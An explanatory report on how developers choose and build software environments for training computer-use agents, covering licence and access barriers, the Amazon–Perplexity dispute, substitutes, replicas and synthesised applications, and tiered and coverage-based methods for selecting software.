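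The labels in Gym-Anything record a product's price and whether it is open source, but not licence clauses on automation, benchmarking or machine learning, so a "free" label doesn't show that the licence permits agent training. Open-source licences are safer because, by the usual definition, they allow people to run the program for any purpose. For other software, someone has to read the terms for the exact version in use and keep a copy, since vendors revise them.

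### Access by agreement

The simplest way past most of these barriers is to get the vendor's permission, and some vendors already give developers a place to experiment. ServiceNow, whose cloud platform handles IT requests and other internal services for large companies, offers free developer instances, which are separate copies of the platform with their own data. Its researchers used them for WorkArena (2024), a test in which agents fill in forms, filter lists and order equipment. Salesforce's researchers built CRMArena (2024) in a similar way, loading an invented company's customer records into a Salesforce test organisation. But agents in CRMArena mainly query the data through a programming interface, so they get little practice using the graphical interface.

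These instances contain the real product, including its awkward menus and slow pages, but they run on the vendor's servers. The vendor therefore decides how many a developer may have, when to update them and when to shut them down. *WebHarbor* lists WorkArena among the tests whose installation and resets take so many resources that repeated evaluation and reinforcement learning are difficult. A few instances are enough for a test with a few hundred attempts, but reinforcement learning would need many more than ordinary developer programmes are meant to provide.

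AI companies with something to offer in return can negotiate for more. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for an article published by the research group Epoch AI, describe a wave of partnerships between AI laboratories and product companies. Anthropic works with Benchling on software for biology research, and OpenAI works with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. Barber and Denain think it likely that the product companies often help create environments or tasks, but they don't know the details.

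If they are right, the screening criteria depend on who is applying them. A university group that wants to release its environments has to exclude any software that others can't install for free. A large laboratory can buy licences and sign contracts, so it can negotiate for an organisational account, but outsiders then can't repeat the training or check the results. The choice of software may also depend on which companies want a partnership, which is unrelated to how much work people do in their programs.

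### Companies that refuse agents

Amazon, by contrast, has gone furthest to keep AI companies' bots out. In August 2025 it changed its robots.txt file to exclude bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. A robots.txt file lists which parts of a site bots may visit, but bots can ignore it.

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an AI assistant that shops for users. According to The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity’s Comet agent could define how AI is*, the complaint alleges unauthorised access and a breach of Amazon's terms of service, which prohibit automated tools. A district court granted a preliminary injunction that kept the assistant out of Amazon's store.

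On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, overturned the injunction. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, applies to a person who accesses a computer without permission. According to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the judges held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person" and that the users, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's servers. They limited the decision to the meaning of "access" in that law and to the facts of this case. They added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

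The court left this ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then turned to contract law, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. People who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent violated the conditions they had agreed to.

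The August ruling probably does little for developers who want to train on live sites. Perplexity benefited because its customers sent the assistant to the store. A training run has no customer. The developer writes the task, starts the browser and sends the agent to the site, so by the same reasoning the developer would be the one accessing it. A developer who opens accounts also agrees to the site's terms, which exposes it to the kind of claim Amazon is now making.

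A favourable judgment wouldn't solve the practical problem either. Sites can block an agent within hours, as Amazon did with Muse, and a training run that loses its environment halfway is of little use.

### The work that the screen removes

Aggarwal and colleagues don't report failures by type of work, but their examples and reasons for failure show where the losses are concentrated. The most common reason for failing the access check, at 54% of failures, is that the software requires an organisational account, which is typical of software that an institution buys for its staff.

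Hospital records systems like Epic are the clearest case, because a nurse, a doctor and a pharmacist see different screens for the same patient, and an order one of them enters creates work for the others. An agent trained only on single-user software gets no practice respecting those roles or noticing that a colleague has already acted. Enterprise systems for purchasing, payroll and customer records pose similar problems because approvals pass from one department to another.

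Finance terminals combine several barriers. The Bloomberg Terminal requires a costly subscription and a personal login, and much of its value lies in live data that a developer can't legally copy. It also has its own system of typed commands, so skill with ordinary menus only partly carries over.

The screen also excludes everyday communication apps. Slack and Zoom need accounts, and tasks in them depend on other people, who may reply late, misunderstand or change their minds. Even with access to the apps, a developer would have to simulate those people.

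The share of products that pass is a poor measure of how much work they cover, because the 20% that pass could represent far more or far less than 20% of the economic weight. Of the five programs at the top of the ranking, Chrome and Visual Studio Code are free to install. Excel, Word and Outlook are mostly paid products, and their free web versions need a Microsoft account, so all three probably fail. Developers who screen a catalogue should report how much economic weight passes in each occupation group, along with the number of products. A product count alone would not show that a group had kept 30 products but lost the three its workers use all day.

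How much a failure matters also depends on the other software in the category. Vendors set their own prices and their own account and credential requirements, so a competitor's product may not have the same barrier, which leaves room for a substitute or a replica. When the work itself requires hardware, switching vendors doesn't help. Every program that controls a milling machine needs a milling machine or a good simulation of one. Hardware accounts for only about 8% of the failures in the access check, but these may be the hardest to make up for.

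## Substitutes, replicas and synthesised applications for closed software

A program that fails the access screen can still be very important to the people who work in it. Developers can give agents some practice at that work in three ways. They can install a substitute, a different real program from the same category. They can build a replica, which imitates the particular product. Or they can generate a synthesised application, which does the same kind of work without copying any product. Gym-Anything relies on substitutes, CUA-Gym mostly on replicas, and SoftwareGym on synthesised applications.

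### How a free program inherits a closed one's slot

Aggarwal and colleagues fill most of their slots in order of economic weight. When the next product in line has failed the screen, a language model ranks the usable products in the same category by similarity to it, and the most similar one takes the slot. The selection program then marks the closed product as covered so that it doesn't come up again.

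Their example is the Bloomberg Terminal. Its estimated weight of $79.5 billion would easily put it on the list, but no one can run it in a sandbox, so the nearest usable program of its kind takes its place. That program may have too little weight to make the list by itself. For instance, a free charting program with a weight of $200 million might be included only because it substitutes for the terminal.

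Substituting a free charting program for the terminal is reasonable if the aim is to give agents some practice with financial data. But counting the full $79.5 billion as work the environments now cover would be a mistake, because traders also use the terminal to message each other and price bonds, which the charting program may not support.

How close the substitute is depends on the category. Any two spreadsheet programs share cells, formulas and sheets, but a category such as financial data platforms could contain a charting program, a news reader and a bond database, which have little in common. The rule sets no minimum closeness, so the model always finds a closest product, even if it is a poor match.

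The best substitutes support most of the same tasks as the closed software. Hospital image viewers, for example, generally read the same standard file format, DICOM. An agent that learns to find and measure a tumour in a free viewer has learned something useful for a closed one, even if the layout is different. A substitute is also real software, with the odd dialogs and rarely used features that accumulate over years of use.

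### What the 429 substitutions leave unclear

Gym-Anything made about 429 substitutions while selecting about 488 products. If each substitution filled a separate slot, 88% of the selected products would be substitutes, and only about 59 would be original choices.

Several closed products may have been replaced by the same substitute. LibreOffice Calc could stand in for Excel, Google Sheets and Apple Numbers, which would count as three substitutions but add only one application to the selection. The published totals don't show how often this happened. They also cover the full selection of 488, while the developers built environments for only 200, so the number of substitutes among those 200 could be quite different.

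Knowing how much of the economic weight depends on substitutes would be more useful. The share is probably large, because most of the top-ranked programs are paid products. A developer who uses this method should publish a list of the closed products, giving each one's substitute, its weight and the main tasks the substitute can't reproduce, so that readers can judge how far to trust the weights.

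### From free to commercial software

Aggarwal and colleagues call it an open question how well performance on free alternatives predicts performance on the commercial programs. There are two questions here: whether an agent that scores well in the free program also scores well in the commercial one, and whether training in the free program improves the agent's performance in the commercial one.

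A strong model may score well in both LibreOffice Calc and Excel because it learned a lot about spreadsheets in pretraining, but further training in one might add little to its performance in the other. Excel may even be easier for it, because many more people have written about Excel.

Their own training experiment gives some reason for caution. When they trained on only some of the 200 programs, the model improved on the rest by about a quarter as much as it did when trained on all of them. But that figure is an average over all the excluded programs, so it doesn't show how much an agent gains from practising in a program similar to the one in the test.

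Testing directly whether training in the free program carries over to the commercial one would be affordable, because testing needs far fewer copies than training. A developer could buy ten commercial licences, write a hundred tasks that make sense in both programs, and test the agent in each program before and after training it in the free one. If its score rose from 30 to 50 in the free program and from 35 to 42 in the commercial one, about a third of the gain would have carried over. OSWorld already includes a small set of Windows tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint, which would cover part of the work for office software.

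### Building replicas with coding agents

When a product has no good substitute, a developer can build an imitation. Wang and colleagues imitated 94 web applications and called the collection CUA-Gym-Hub. It covers Epic, Salesforce, Slack and Zoom, none of which Gym-Anything could use directly, as well as the personnel system Workday and the legal database Westlaw.

Three AI agents build each replica. A planning agent reads the product's documentation, collects screenshots and lists the features that different kinds of user need. From this it writes a design, a data model and a prioritised list of things to build. A coding agent then writes the application, which runs entirely in a browser. A testing agent tries every button and field on the list and reports whatever doesn't match the design. The coding agent fixes the faults and the testing agent tests again, until no serious faults remain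 or they reach the limit on rounds. Replicas that still have serious faults go to a person for review and stay out of the release until someone resolves the faults.

The testing agent mainly compares the replica with the plan, and with screenshots of the real product where it has them. If the planning agent writes a plan that misdescribes how Epic handles a change of medication, the coding agent will build the mistake and the testing agent will approve it, though a nurse who uses Epic every day might notice it within minutes.

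The replicas are also small, averaging about 6,100 lines of code, 15 screens and six kinds of record. The largest has about 13,100 lines. One of the larger ones imitates the control panel of Amazon Web Services, whose real version manages more than 200 services. Replicas this small can include the main screens and the most common operations, but very little else.

### State injection and session isolation

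A major advantage of a replica is that its developer controls everything in it. A script can load any starting data without changing the program, a technique called state injection. The same mail replica can start with an empty inbox, a few unanswered messages about a deadline, or a backlog of hundreds, and each allows different tasks.

Session isolation separates parallel attempts that share one running copy of the replica. Each attempt has its own session number, and the replica stores all of the attempt's changes under that number, so resetting one session clears only that attempt's changes.

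The replica can also list exactly which data changed between the start and end of an attempt. A script can check whether an agent renamed a Slack channel correctly by reading the old and new names from this list. With a substitute, someone first has to find out where the program stores its data and how to read it.

### What the replicas leave out

Wang and colleagues removed some parts of the real products on purpose and list other missing parts as limitations. An agent can't practise using any of these parts.

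| Missing from the replicas | What agents get less practice in |
|---|---|
| Sign-in pages and single sign-on | Logging in, and noticing that a session has expired |
| Connections to other companies' products | Checking that a change in one product reached another |
| Network delays | Waiting for a page to load before acting |
| Request limits and server faults | Recognising a failed action and retrying it safely |
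| Live notifications and sharing between accounts | Responding to changes that other people make |
| Real payments | Handling a refused or duplicated payment |

For the last two rows, the replicas contain stand-ins that always respond the same way. The Slack replica also doesn't show who is online and lacks administrator rules for the workspace.

Some of these omissions make training easier. If the server never fails, a failed attempt is more likely to be the agent's own fault, so its score is a better guide to what it should change. But an agent that has never seen a save fail may not check whether its work was saved. Developers have the source code, so they could add such faults later, for example by making one save in fifty fail with an error message and writing tasks that require the agent to notice.

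### Evidence from WebArena

Wang and colleagues trained two models of different sizes and tested them on WebArena, whose sites were not among the replicas, and on OSWorld-Verified.

| Model | WebArena before | WebArena after | OSWorld-Verified before | OSWorld-Verified after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (35 billion parameters) | 40.8% | 44.5% | 54.5% | 62.1% |
| Larger (397 billion parameters) | 54.0% | 56.0% | 62.2% | 72.6% |

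The paper concludes that the skill generalises to other browser environments. The results give some support for this, but the gains on WebArena are small. For the larger model, two percentage points would be about 16 of WebArena's 812 tasks, and the largest training runs were not repeated, so chance could account for some of the difference. Both models improved at least twice as much on the desktop test, although 94 of the 110 environments were web applications.

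The training also included 16 real desktop applications and demonstrations from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Either could have helped on WebArena, so the experiment can't show how much the replicas contributed. Training one model on the replicas alone and another on the desktop applications alone would separate their effects.

WebArena's self-hosted sites also resemble the replicas more closely than the live versions of Slack or Salesforce do. A gain on WebArena shows that the agents learned more than the layouts of the 94 replicas, but not that they can use the products those replicas imitate.

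### Buying a replica

Developers can also buy replicas from specialist companies. In early 2026, Barber and Denain reported prices of about $20,000 for a website and about $300,000 for a complex product. At those rates, 94 replicas would cost between $1.9 million and $28 million.

Buyers have complained that some replicas are full of bugs. In training, a bug does the same damage as the CAPTCHA in the earlier example. Agents may also adapt to it. If a replica's Save button works only on the second click, an agent will learn to click twice. In a real payment form, an agent with that habit could send the money twice.

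Before paying, a buyer should ask someone who uses the real product at work to spend an hour or two in the replica, because the seller's demonstration is likely to stick to the features that work.

### Synthesised applications in SoftwareGym

Jin and colleagues generated 182 desktop applications in twelve categories, including spreadsheets, image editors, mail programs and chat. They made many programs that do similar things in different ways, to avoid overfitting to specific applications.

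For each category, an AI agent lists the functions that a mature product would have. Other agents then design several versions with the same functions but different interfaces. Any two versions must differ in at least two of four respects: navigation, screen layout, how users browse files or other items, and the position of the controls.

The pipeline also compares the designs mathematically. It turns each one into a tree, in which a window contains panels and the panels contain buttons and fields. It ignores text, colours and fonts. The distance between two designs is the smallest number of additions, deletions and replacements that turns one tree into the other, divided by the size of the larger tree:

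*d<sub>ij</sub>* = min{1, TED(*T<sub>i</sub>*, *T<sub>j</sub>*) / max(|*T<sub>i</sub>*|, |*T<sub>j</sub>*|)}

TED (tree-edit distance) is the number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other, and |*T*| is the number of elements in a tree. For example, two trees with 80 and 100 elements that are 70 changes apart have a distance of 0.7. If any two designs are closer than 0.6, the pipeline replaces the least distinctive one.

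Coding agents left to themselves repeatedly produce nearly the same program. When Jin and colleagues told them only that ten layouts should differ, the average distance between the layouts was 4.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. Their full procedure raised it to 83.6.

Coding agents then write each application, and a separate AI agent tests it with mouse and keyboard. The coding agents try to fix the failures it reports, in up to two rounds of repair. The mean task pass rate rose from 54.9% for the first versions to 81.1% after one round and 91.5% after two. In a comparison on 36 applications, agents that received the test results raised the pass rate from 50.4% to 83.1%. Agents that could read only the source code made no progress and ended at 48.8%.

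The 91.5% measures how reliably the applications work, and it is probably an overestimate. The same tests guided the repairs, so functions outside the tests may fail more often. However, some of the remaining failures may be mistakes by the testing agent.

In a sample of 20, each application took about four hours and $71 of model use, so all 182 would cost roughly $13,000. That is less than the reported price of one website replica, although a seller's price also covers staff and profit.

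Synthesised applications are less complete than real software. Jin and colleagues report that the applications in eight categories cover 78.8% of the functions of the corresponding real programs, but they count a function as covered if any application in the category has it, so a single synthesised spreadsheet may cover far less. All twelve categories are everyday software, and none is for hospital records, engineering design or company accounting. The method could in principle extend to these, but someone would have to know what a mature hospital system does before an agent could write one.

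### Training on synthesised and on real programs

SoftwareGym comes close to testing the idea behind substitution. Jin and colleagues trained one copy of a nine-billion-parameter model on 3,715 trajectories from synthesised applications and another on the same number from the real programs in OSWorld. They tested both on 244 OSWorld tasks. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

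| Program in the test | Before training | After training on synthesised programs | After training on real programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 28.3% | 58.7% | 54.3% |
| VS Code | 30.4% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| GIMP | 53.8% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| LibreOffice Writer | 56.5% | 65.2% | 69.6% |
| LibreOffice Impress (slides) | 48.9% | 53.2% | 68.1% |
| LibreOffice Calc | 27.7% | 31.9% | 44.7% |
| All eight programs | 41.4% | 57.0% | 61.5% |

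Overall, the synthesised applications produced more than three-quarters of the gain that the real ones did, without the model practising in the programs it was tested on. They were at least as good as the real ones for the browser, the code editor and the image editor, but produced only about a quarter of the real applications' gain for spreadsheets and slides.

Jin and colleagues don't explain this difference. Spreadsheet tasks may depend more on detailed functions that a small synthesised program lacks, while web browsing depends more on reading pages and clicking the right thing. The differences for single programs are uncertain because they rest on only 23 tasks for VS Code and 47 for Calc. They also shrink when scores are averaged over the three attempts. By that measure, the Calc score rose from 14.2 to 24.1 with synthesised programs and to 29.8 with real ones.

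The model trained on both sets of trajectories had twice as much data but solved 58.6% of the OSWorld tasks, slightly fewer than the model trained only on real programs. It did best on a separate test in the synthesised applications, at 47.5%, compared with 40.0% and 33.3% for the other two models.

The synthesised applications covered every kind of program in the test, including spreadsheets and browsers. The results therefore show that skill can transfer between programs of the same kind, though how much varies a lot by kind. They provide little evidence about whether skill would transfer from office software to a hospital system, which limits their use to anyone replacing closed professional software.

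### A whole computer with a history

Real programs are full of old data, and much office work consists of finding the right piece of it. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes WildAWM, which generates such data along with the software. WildAWM combines synthesised services and files with 15 mirrored websites from WebHarbor, so it is partly a collection of replicas.

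A coding agent invents a person with a job, contacts and several activities in progress. It then plans that person's days one after another and writes a program that makes the matching changes to files, messages and website accounts. The pipeline keeps a day only if two separate runs of this program give the same result. The project created 640 starting states this way, about 18 for each invented person. A typical one contains almost fifty times as much text as a starting state in CUA-Gym.

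In one of the 341 tasks, a technician is installing a wall of screens in a sports bar. The agent has to find the client's approval in an old chat, compare a stock list with two other documents, and put the right surge protector in an online shopping cart. Two products have identical specifications, and only the photographs show which one has the white case and the display. The agent then writes a note and messages a colleague. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra solved about 60% of the tasks in a validation set.

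Wang, Wu and colleagues trained two models in these environments, and both improved on all eight outside tests. The larger model rose from 53.5% to 67.3% on WebArena, from 33.2 to 49.2 on OSWorld-Verified and from 13.2 to 21.7 on OSWorld 2.0. The smaller model rose only from 0.9 to 1.0 on OSWorld 2.0.

These gains are larger than CUA-Gym's on WebArena, but the two projects used different base models and tools. WildAWM's agents can type commands and call services directly through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to software. A typical task involves about one website, two or three such services and five files, so agents get relatively little practice using a screen.

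Some of the improvement also comes from learning to send valid commands. Without the penalty for badly formed commands, the larger model reached only 40.8 on OSWorld-Verified, losing about half its gain. WildAWM had no comparison group trained on real software, so it can't show how much an agent loses by training in an artificial computer.

### The legal risk of copying an interface

A developer who imitates a product may face claims under copyright, trademark and contract law. US copyright does not protect a method of operation. In *Lotus v. Borland* (1995), a federal appeals court held that the menu commands of the spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3 were such a method, so a competitor could copy them. The Supreme Court split evenly on the case in 1996, which left the decision standing but set no national precedent. The case concerned a competing product, not a replica for training AI. Copyright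 can still protect icons, pictures and written text, and trade dress law can protect a product's distinctive overall look.

In 2025, according to The New York Times, lawyers for United Airlines sent a takedown notice to the start-up AGI, which had copied the airline's website to train agents. AGI removed United's logo and renamed its replica Fly Unified.

Wang and colleagues describe similar precautions for the public release of CUA-Gym-Hub. Slack becomes "team-chat-mock", neutral colours replace the distinctive ones, and the release contains no logos or screenshots of the original products. The coding agent writes its own text for the interface. These changes probably reduce the training value very little, because an agent has to cope with different colours and names anyway.

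A person checks replicas of financial, health care and government services before release. If a product's terms forbid even imitating its functions, the developers plan to withhold the replica and publish a generic one from the same category instead. The public collection may therefore lose some of the specialised tools that are hardest to replace.

SoftwareGym carries less legal risk because its applications don't imitate the look of any one product. WildAWM carries more because it uses mirrored websites, such as the copy of Amazon in the surge protector task. Keeping replicas private lowers the chance of a complaint but doesn't make the copying lawful.

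### The three options compared

| | Substitute | Replica | Synthesised application |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fidelity** | Complete real software, but a different product | Main screens and functions of the wanted product, without logins, delays or faults | Typical functions of a category, with no particular product's layout |
| **Cost** | No licence fee, but someone has to install it and find data | About $20,000 for a website and $300,000 for a complex product, if bought | About $71 in model use per application in SoftwareGym |
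| **Control** | Full control of the data, but each program needs its own scripts | Scripts can set, read and reset all data in the same way | Full control of the data and the source code |
| **Known transfer** | Open question for the commercial originals | Gains of 3.7 and 2.0 points on WebArena, with real desktop programs also in the training | From 41.4% to 57.0% on OSWorld, compared with 61.5% after training on the real programs |

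## Dividing the slots among high-value, occupational and niche software

Even after the access screen, a developer usually has far more usable programs than slots. Aggarwal and colleagues had about 3,400 candidates for 200 environments. Taking the candidates in order of economic weight, the simplest method, would fill many of the slots with programs that do nearly the same thing.

### Why one ranking fails

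Suppose $1 trillion of economic activity runs through spreadsheets, and three products account for 70%, 20% and 5% of it. The third product has a weight of $50 billion. The specialist program in the earlier example, which accounted for most of the computer work in its occupation, had a weight of $21 billion. A developer who follows the ranking would build environments for all three spreadsheet products before building one for the specialist program.

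An agent that has practised in the first two spreadsheets can probably already do most of the work people do in the third, because all three have cells, formulas and charts. Even if the $50 billion is a good estimate of the value of that work, the developer needs to know how much more the agent could do with the third spreadsheet in the set than without it. A ranking can't show this, because it gives each program one fixed number, and the benefit of adding a program depends on what else is in the set.

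Taking only the leading product in each category would remove the duplicate spreadsheets but still leave a bias toward office software, because most of the highest-weighted categories are office software.

### Gym-Anything's tiers

Aggarwal and colleagues split their selection into five tiers, each with its own budget and rule. The second tier has two parts with separate budgets.

| Tier | Slots | Selection rule | What it protects |
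|---|---|---|---|
| Economic core | 100 | Highest weight overall | The programs most people work in |
| Strategic domains | 100 | Healthcare, education, protective services, transportation | Essential services |
| STEM domains | 100 | Architecture and engineering; computing and mathematics; life, physical and social science | Technical software with few users |
| Domain diversity | 116 | Rotation through the 22 SOC major groups, about five each | Groups with low total pay or little computer work |
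| Niche | 44 | Products unique to one occupation or domain | Tools with no general counterpart |
| Category fill | 40 | Categories with no product yet, highest weight first | Kinds of software the other tiers missed |

Overall weight alone determines only the first 100 of these 500 slots. It also has some influence on the rest, because the slots in each tier are filled one occupation at a time, from the largest GDP to the smallest.

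The developers chose the strategic domains by judgement rather than from the GDP data. Their choice makes up for some known weaknesses of the ranking, such as the low weight it gives to software for poorly paid school and care staff. However, the budget has an unexplained gap, because four domains at the stated 20 slots each would use 80 slots, not 100.

The rotation gives farming, fishing and forestry as many turns as management, but a group's turns can go to fairly general programs that its workers use. The niche tier avoids this by accepting only products specific to a single occupation or domain. The last tier selects by category instead of occupation, so it can include a kind of software that many occupations use a little but none uses much.

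The tiers favour some groups more than the rotation suggests. Healthcare covers two SOC major groups (practitioners and support staff), so the strategic and STEM domains correspond to eight of the 22 groups. Those eight get 200 slots of their own and about 42 from the rotation, or nearly half of the total. The other 14 groups are guaranteed only about 74.

### From 500 products to 200 environments

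Aggarwal and colleagues built only 200 of the roughly 500 programs they selected. The published budgets cover only the larger selection, so the split among the 200 is unclear. If they cut every tier in proportion, about two programs per group would remain in the rotation and about 18 in total in the niche tier.

Because of a bug in the selection code, 53 of the 200 environments were for programs that the corrected code would have left out of the 200. The developers kept these environments because they had already spent the computing time on them. All 53 belong to the larger selection of 500.

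This does little harm to training, since an environment works equally well whichever rule selected it. It matters more to anyone who cites the collection as a test of GDP-based selection, because about a quarter of the programs were included by mistake and displaced 53 others that the method ranked higher.

### A worked example with four slots

The effect of each rule is easier to see on a small scale. The following eight programs and their weights are invented.

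| Program | Weight | Occupation group | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | 90 | Business | Open |
| Word processor | 70 | Office | Open |
| Market terminal | 60 | Business | Closed |
| E-mail | 50 | Office | Account needed |
| Hospital records | 30 | Health | Closed, but has an open substitute |
| Computer-aided design (CAD) | 15 | Engineering | Open |
| Farm records | 2 | Farming | Open |
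| Geology | 1 | Science | Open |

The weights add up to 318, and the developer has four slots for six groups.

| Rule | Programs | Weight | Groups | Groups left untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest weight | Spreadsheet, word processor, market terminal, e-mail | 270 | 2 | Health, engineering, farming, science |
| Highest weight among open programs | Spreadsheet, word processor, CAD, farm records | 177 | 4 | Health, science |
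| One per group, substitutes allowed | Spreadsheet, word processor, hospital substitute, CAD | 205 | 4 | Farming, science |
| The same, with one slot reserved for farm records | Spreadsheet, word processor, hospital substitute, farm records | 192 | 4 | Engineering, science |

Choosing by weight alone captures 85% of the total, but the agent never sees a patient's chart or a three-dimensional drawing. The developer also can't run two of the four programs, the terminal and the mail program, unless someone negotiates access. Without them, the total is 160.

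If the developer considers only open programs, farm records gets a slot with a weight of 2. This happens because the hospital system is closed and the rule doesn't cover its substitute, not because anyone decided that farming matters more than health.

Allowing substitutes brings health back into the selection, but the total of 205 credits the substitute with the closed system's full weight. If the substitute supports only half of the work, the total falls to 190. It is still a better use of the slot than the farm program if it supports at least 7% of the hospital work, so the choice holds even if the estimate is far off.

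Reserving a slot for farm records reduces the weight by 13 units, or about 6%, and leaves the number of groups at four. It may also reduce the range of abilities, which an occupation count doesn't measure. A farm record system consists largely of forms and tables, much like the hospital system, while the CAD program it replaces is the only one of the four that requires the agent to work in three dimensions.

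The last three rules all leave market data and e-mail untested, although these two uses account for 110 of the 318 units. Both belong to groups that already have a program, so counting groups does not show this gap.

### Selection as a coverage problem

Computer scientists call this kind of choice a maximum-coverage problem. The developer lists the kinds of work that matter and gives each kind *u* a weight *w<sub>u</sub>*. Each program supports some of them. The aim is to find a set *S* of at most *k* programs that maximises

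*F*(*S*) = Σ<sub>*u*</sub> *w<sub>u</sub>* × *y<sub>u</sub>*(*S*)

where *y<sub>u</sub>*(*S*) is 1 if at least one program in *S* supports the work and 0 if none does. Each kind of work counts once, so a second spreadsheet that supports nothing new adds nothing. More generally, a program never adds more to a large set than it would add to a smaller part of that set. Mathematicians call a function with this property submodular.

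The usual method is greedy selection. The developer picks the program that adds the most, recalculates what each remaining program would add, and repeats until the slots are full.

Greedy choice can miss the best combination. Suppose there are two slots and four kinds of work: invoices (30), letters (30), payroll (20) and court deadlines (20). An office suite supports invoices and letters, for a total of 60. An accounting program supports invoices and payroll, and a legal case manager supports letters and court deadlines, for a total of 50 each. Greedy choice takes the office suite first, and either of the other two then adds only 20, for a total of 80. The accounting program and the case manager together cover all 100.

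The loss from greedy choice is limited. At any step, adding all *k* programs of the best possible set to the current selection would bring it at least to the best possible value. At least one of those programs would therefore close 1/*k* or more of the remaining gap, and greedy choice takes a program that is at least as good. After *k* steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)<sup>*k*</sup> of the best value. For four slots that is 32%, so greedy choice reaches at least 68% of the best value. As the number of slots grows, the guarantee falls towards 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%.

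According to the survey *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), no method that runs in reasonable (polynomial) time can guarantee more in general, unless P = NP. Most experts doubt that P = NP, which would mean that computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The guarantee improves when programs overlap less. If no program loses more than half of its value because of what else is in the set, greedy choice reaches at least 79% of the best set's value. Without any overlap, it finds the best set.

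*Submodular Maximization Under A Matroid Constraint* (2018) explains that limits on the number of programs per group weaken the guarantee for greedy selection to half of the best possible value. It also notes that greedy selection usually does far better in practice and sometimes comes close to the best possible value. The search method is therefore probably a smaller source of error than the weights, since a different guess at a category's share can double a program's weight.

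Programs differ in how long they take to build, and choosing those with the most weight per day of work can fail badly. Suppose the developer has 20 days. The farm program takes one day and adds 2 units of weight, while the hospital substitute takes 20 days and adds 30. The farm program offers more per day (2 units against 1.5), but building it first leaves 19 days, which is too few for the hospital substitute. The developer ends up with 2 units instead of 30. Some methods for choosing under a budget avoid this problem, and *CAGE* (2026), a paper on coverage algorithms, credits the mathematician Maxim Sviridenko with one that restores the 63% guarantee.

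Some tasks also need several programs at once. For example, an agent needs both a mail program and an accounting program to copy an order from one into the other. Neither program adds anything for this task until the other is in the set, so greedy selection may leave out both.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) met this problem in *Gym-Anything for Robotics* when they applied the tier method to simulations for training robots. They count a physical action as covered only if the chosen simulations supply every capability it needs. Tightening a bolt, for instance, needs both realistic threads and a robot that can limit its torque. Because such capabilities complement each other, Aggarwal and Welleck calculate the best set of simulations for each tier as a whole instead of adding them one at a time. Developers who expect their agents to work across several applications have the same reason to choose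 software as a set.

### What the weights decide

The algorithm finds a good set for whatever weights it receives. Suppose the developer in the eight-program example treats all occupation groups as equally important and measures the share of each group's weight that the set covers. The spreadsheet covers 60% of business and the word processor 58% of office work, while hospital records, CAD, farm records and geology each cover their whole group. The best four programs are then those last four, which have a combined weight of 48 out of 318 and give the agent no practice in a spreadsheet or a word processor.

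Few developers would want that result, but they can't rule it out on mathematical grounds. Counting every dollar equally and counting every group equally are both judgements about whose work matters.

A developer can make the judgement explicit by working out how much total weight is lost by adding each extra group. Suppose a large laboratory has access to all eight programs. The four with the highest weights total 270 units and cover two groups. Replacing e-mail with hospital records adds a third group and lowers the total by 20 units. Replacing the market terminal with CAD adds a fourth and lowers it by another 45. A laboratory that accepts the first exchange and refuses the second values an extra group at between 20 and 45 units.

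Aggarwal and Welleck wanted their simulations to cover housework and care as well as paid jobs, so they used a national survey of how people spend their time. They measured paid work in dollars and everyday activities in hours. Any rate for converting one into the other would have been arbitrary, so they kept the two separate and gave everyday activities 20 of their 120 slots. This split is also a judgement about relative value, but outsiders can see and dispute it more easily than a conversion rate.

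In several tiers, they also maximise the coverage of the weakest domain instead of the total. This prevents one large domain from taking all the slots, but it needs at least as many slots as domains. With four slots and six groups, the weakest group always has zero coverage, so the rule can't distinguish between sets of software.

Their selection includes a tier that Gym-Anything lacks, with eight slots reserved for the capabilities that the earlier tiers cover least, such as handling fluids and cloth. An equivalent for computer use might reserve slots for drawing on a canvas, editing a waveform or rotating a 3D model. Choosing software by occupation provides such variety only indirectly, as the exchange of CAD for farm records showed.

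### GDPval's rule

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, used a simpler rule to choose occupations. It started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, from real estate at 13.8% to information at 5.4%. From each sector, it took up to five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. This gave 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

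GDPval counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its O\*NET tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, were digital. GPT-4o labeled each task as digital or not. This test is less strict than it sounds, since registered nurses and recreation workers both qualified.

Starting with sectors prevents a few well-paid professions from filling the list, but it makes the wage cutoff vary widely between sectors. Concierges are included, with total wages of $1.8 billion, because they rank fifth in real estate. In professional services, fifth place went to project management specialists, at $108.8 billion, so an occupation in that sector could have $100 billion in total wages and still miss the list.

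The cutoffs also exclude whole areas of work. The nine sectors account for about three-quarters of GDP but leave out farming, construction and transport, so a farm record system could not be selected. An occupation whose work is 59% digital is excluded, while one at 61% counts in full. Gym-Anything's weight formula avoids this abrupt change by multiplying an occupation's GDP by the computer-based fraction of its work.

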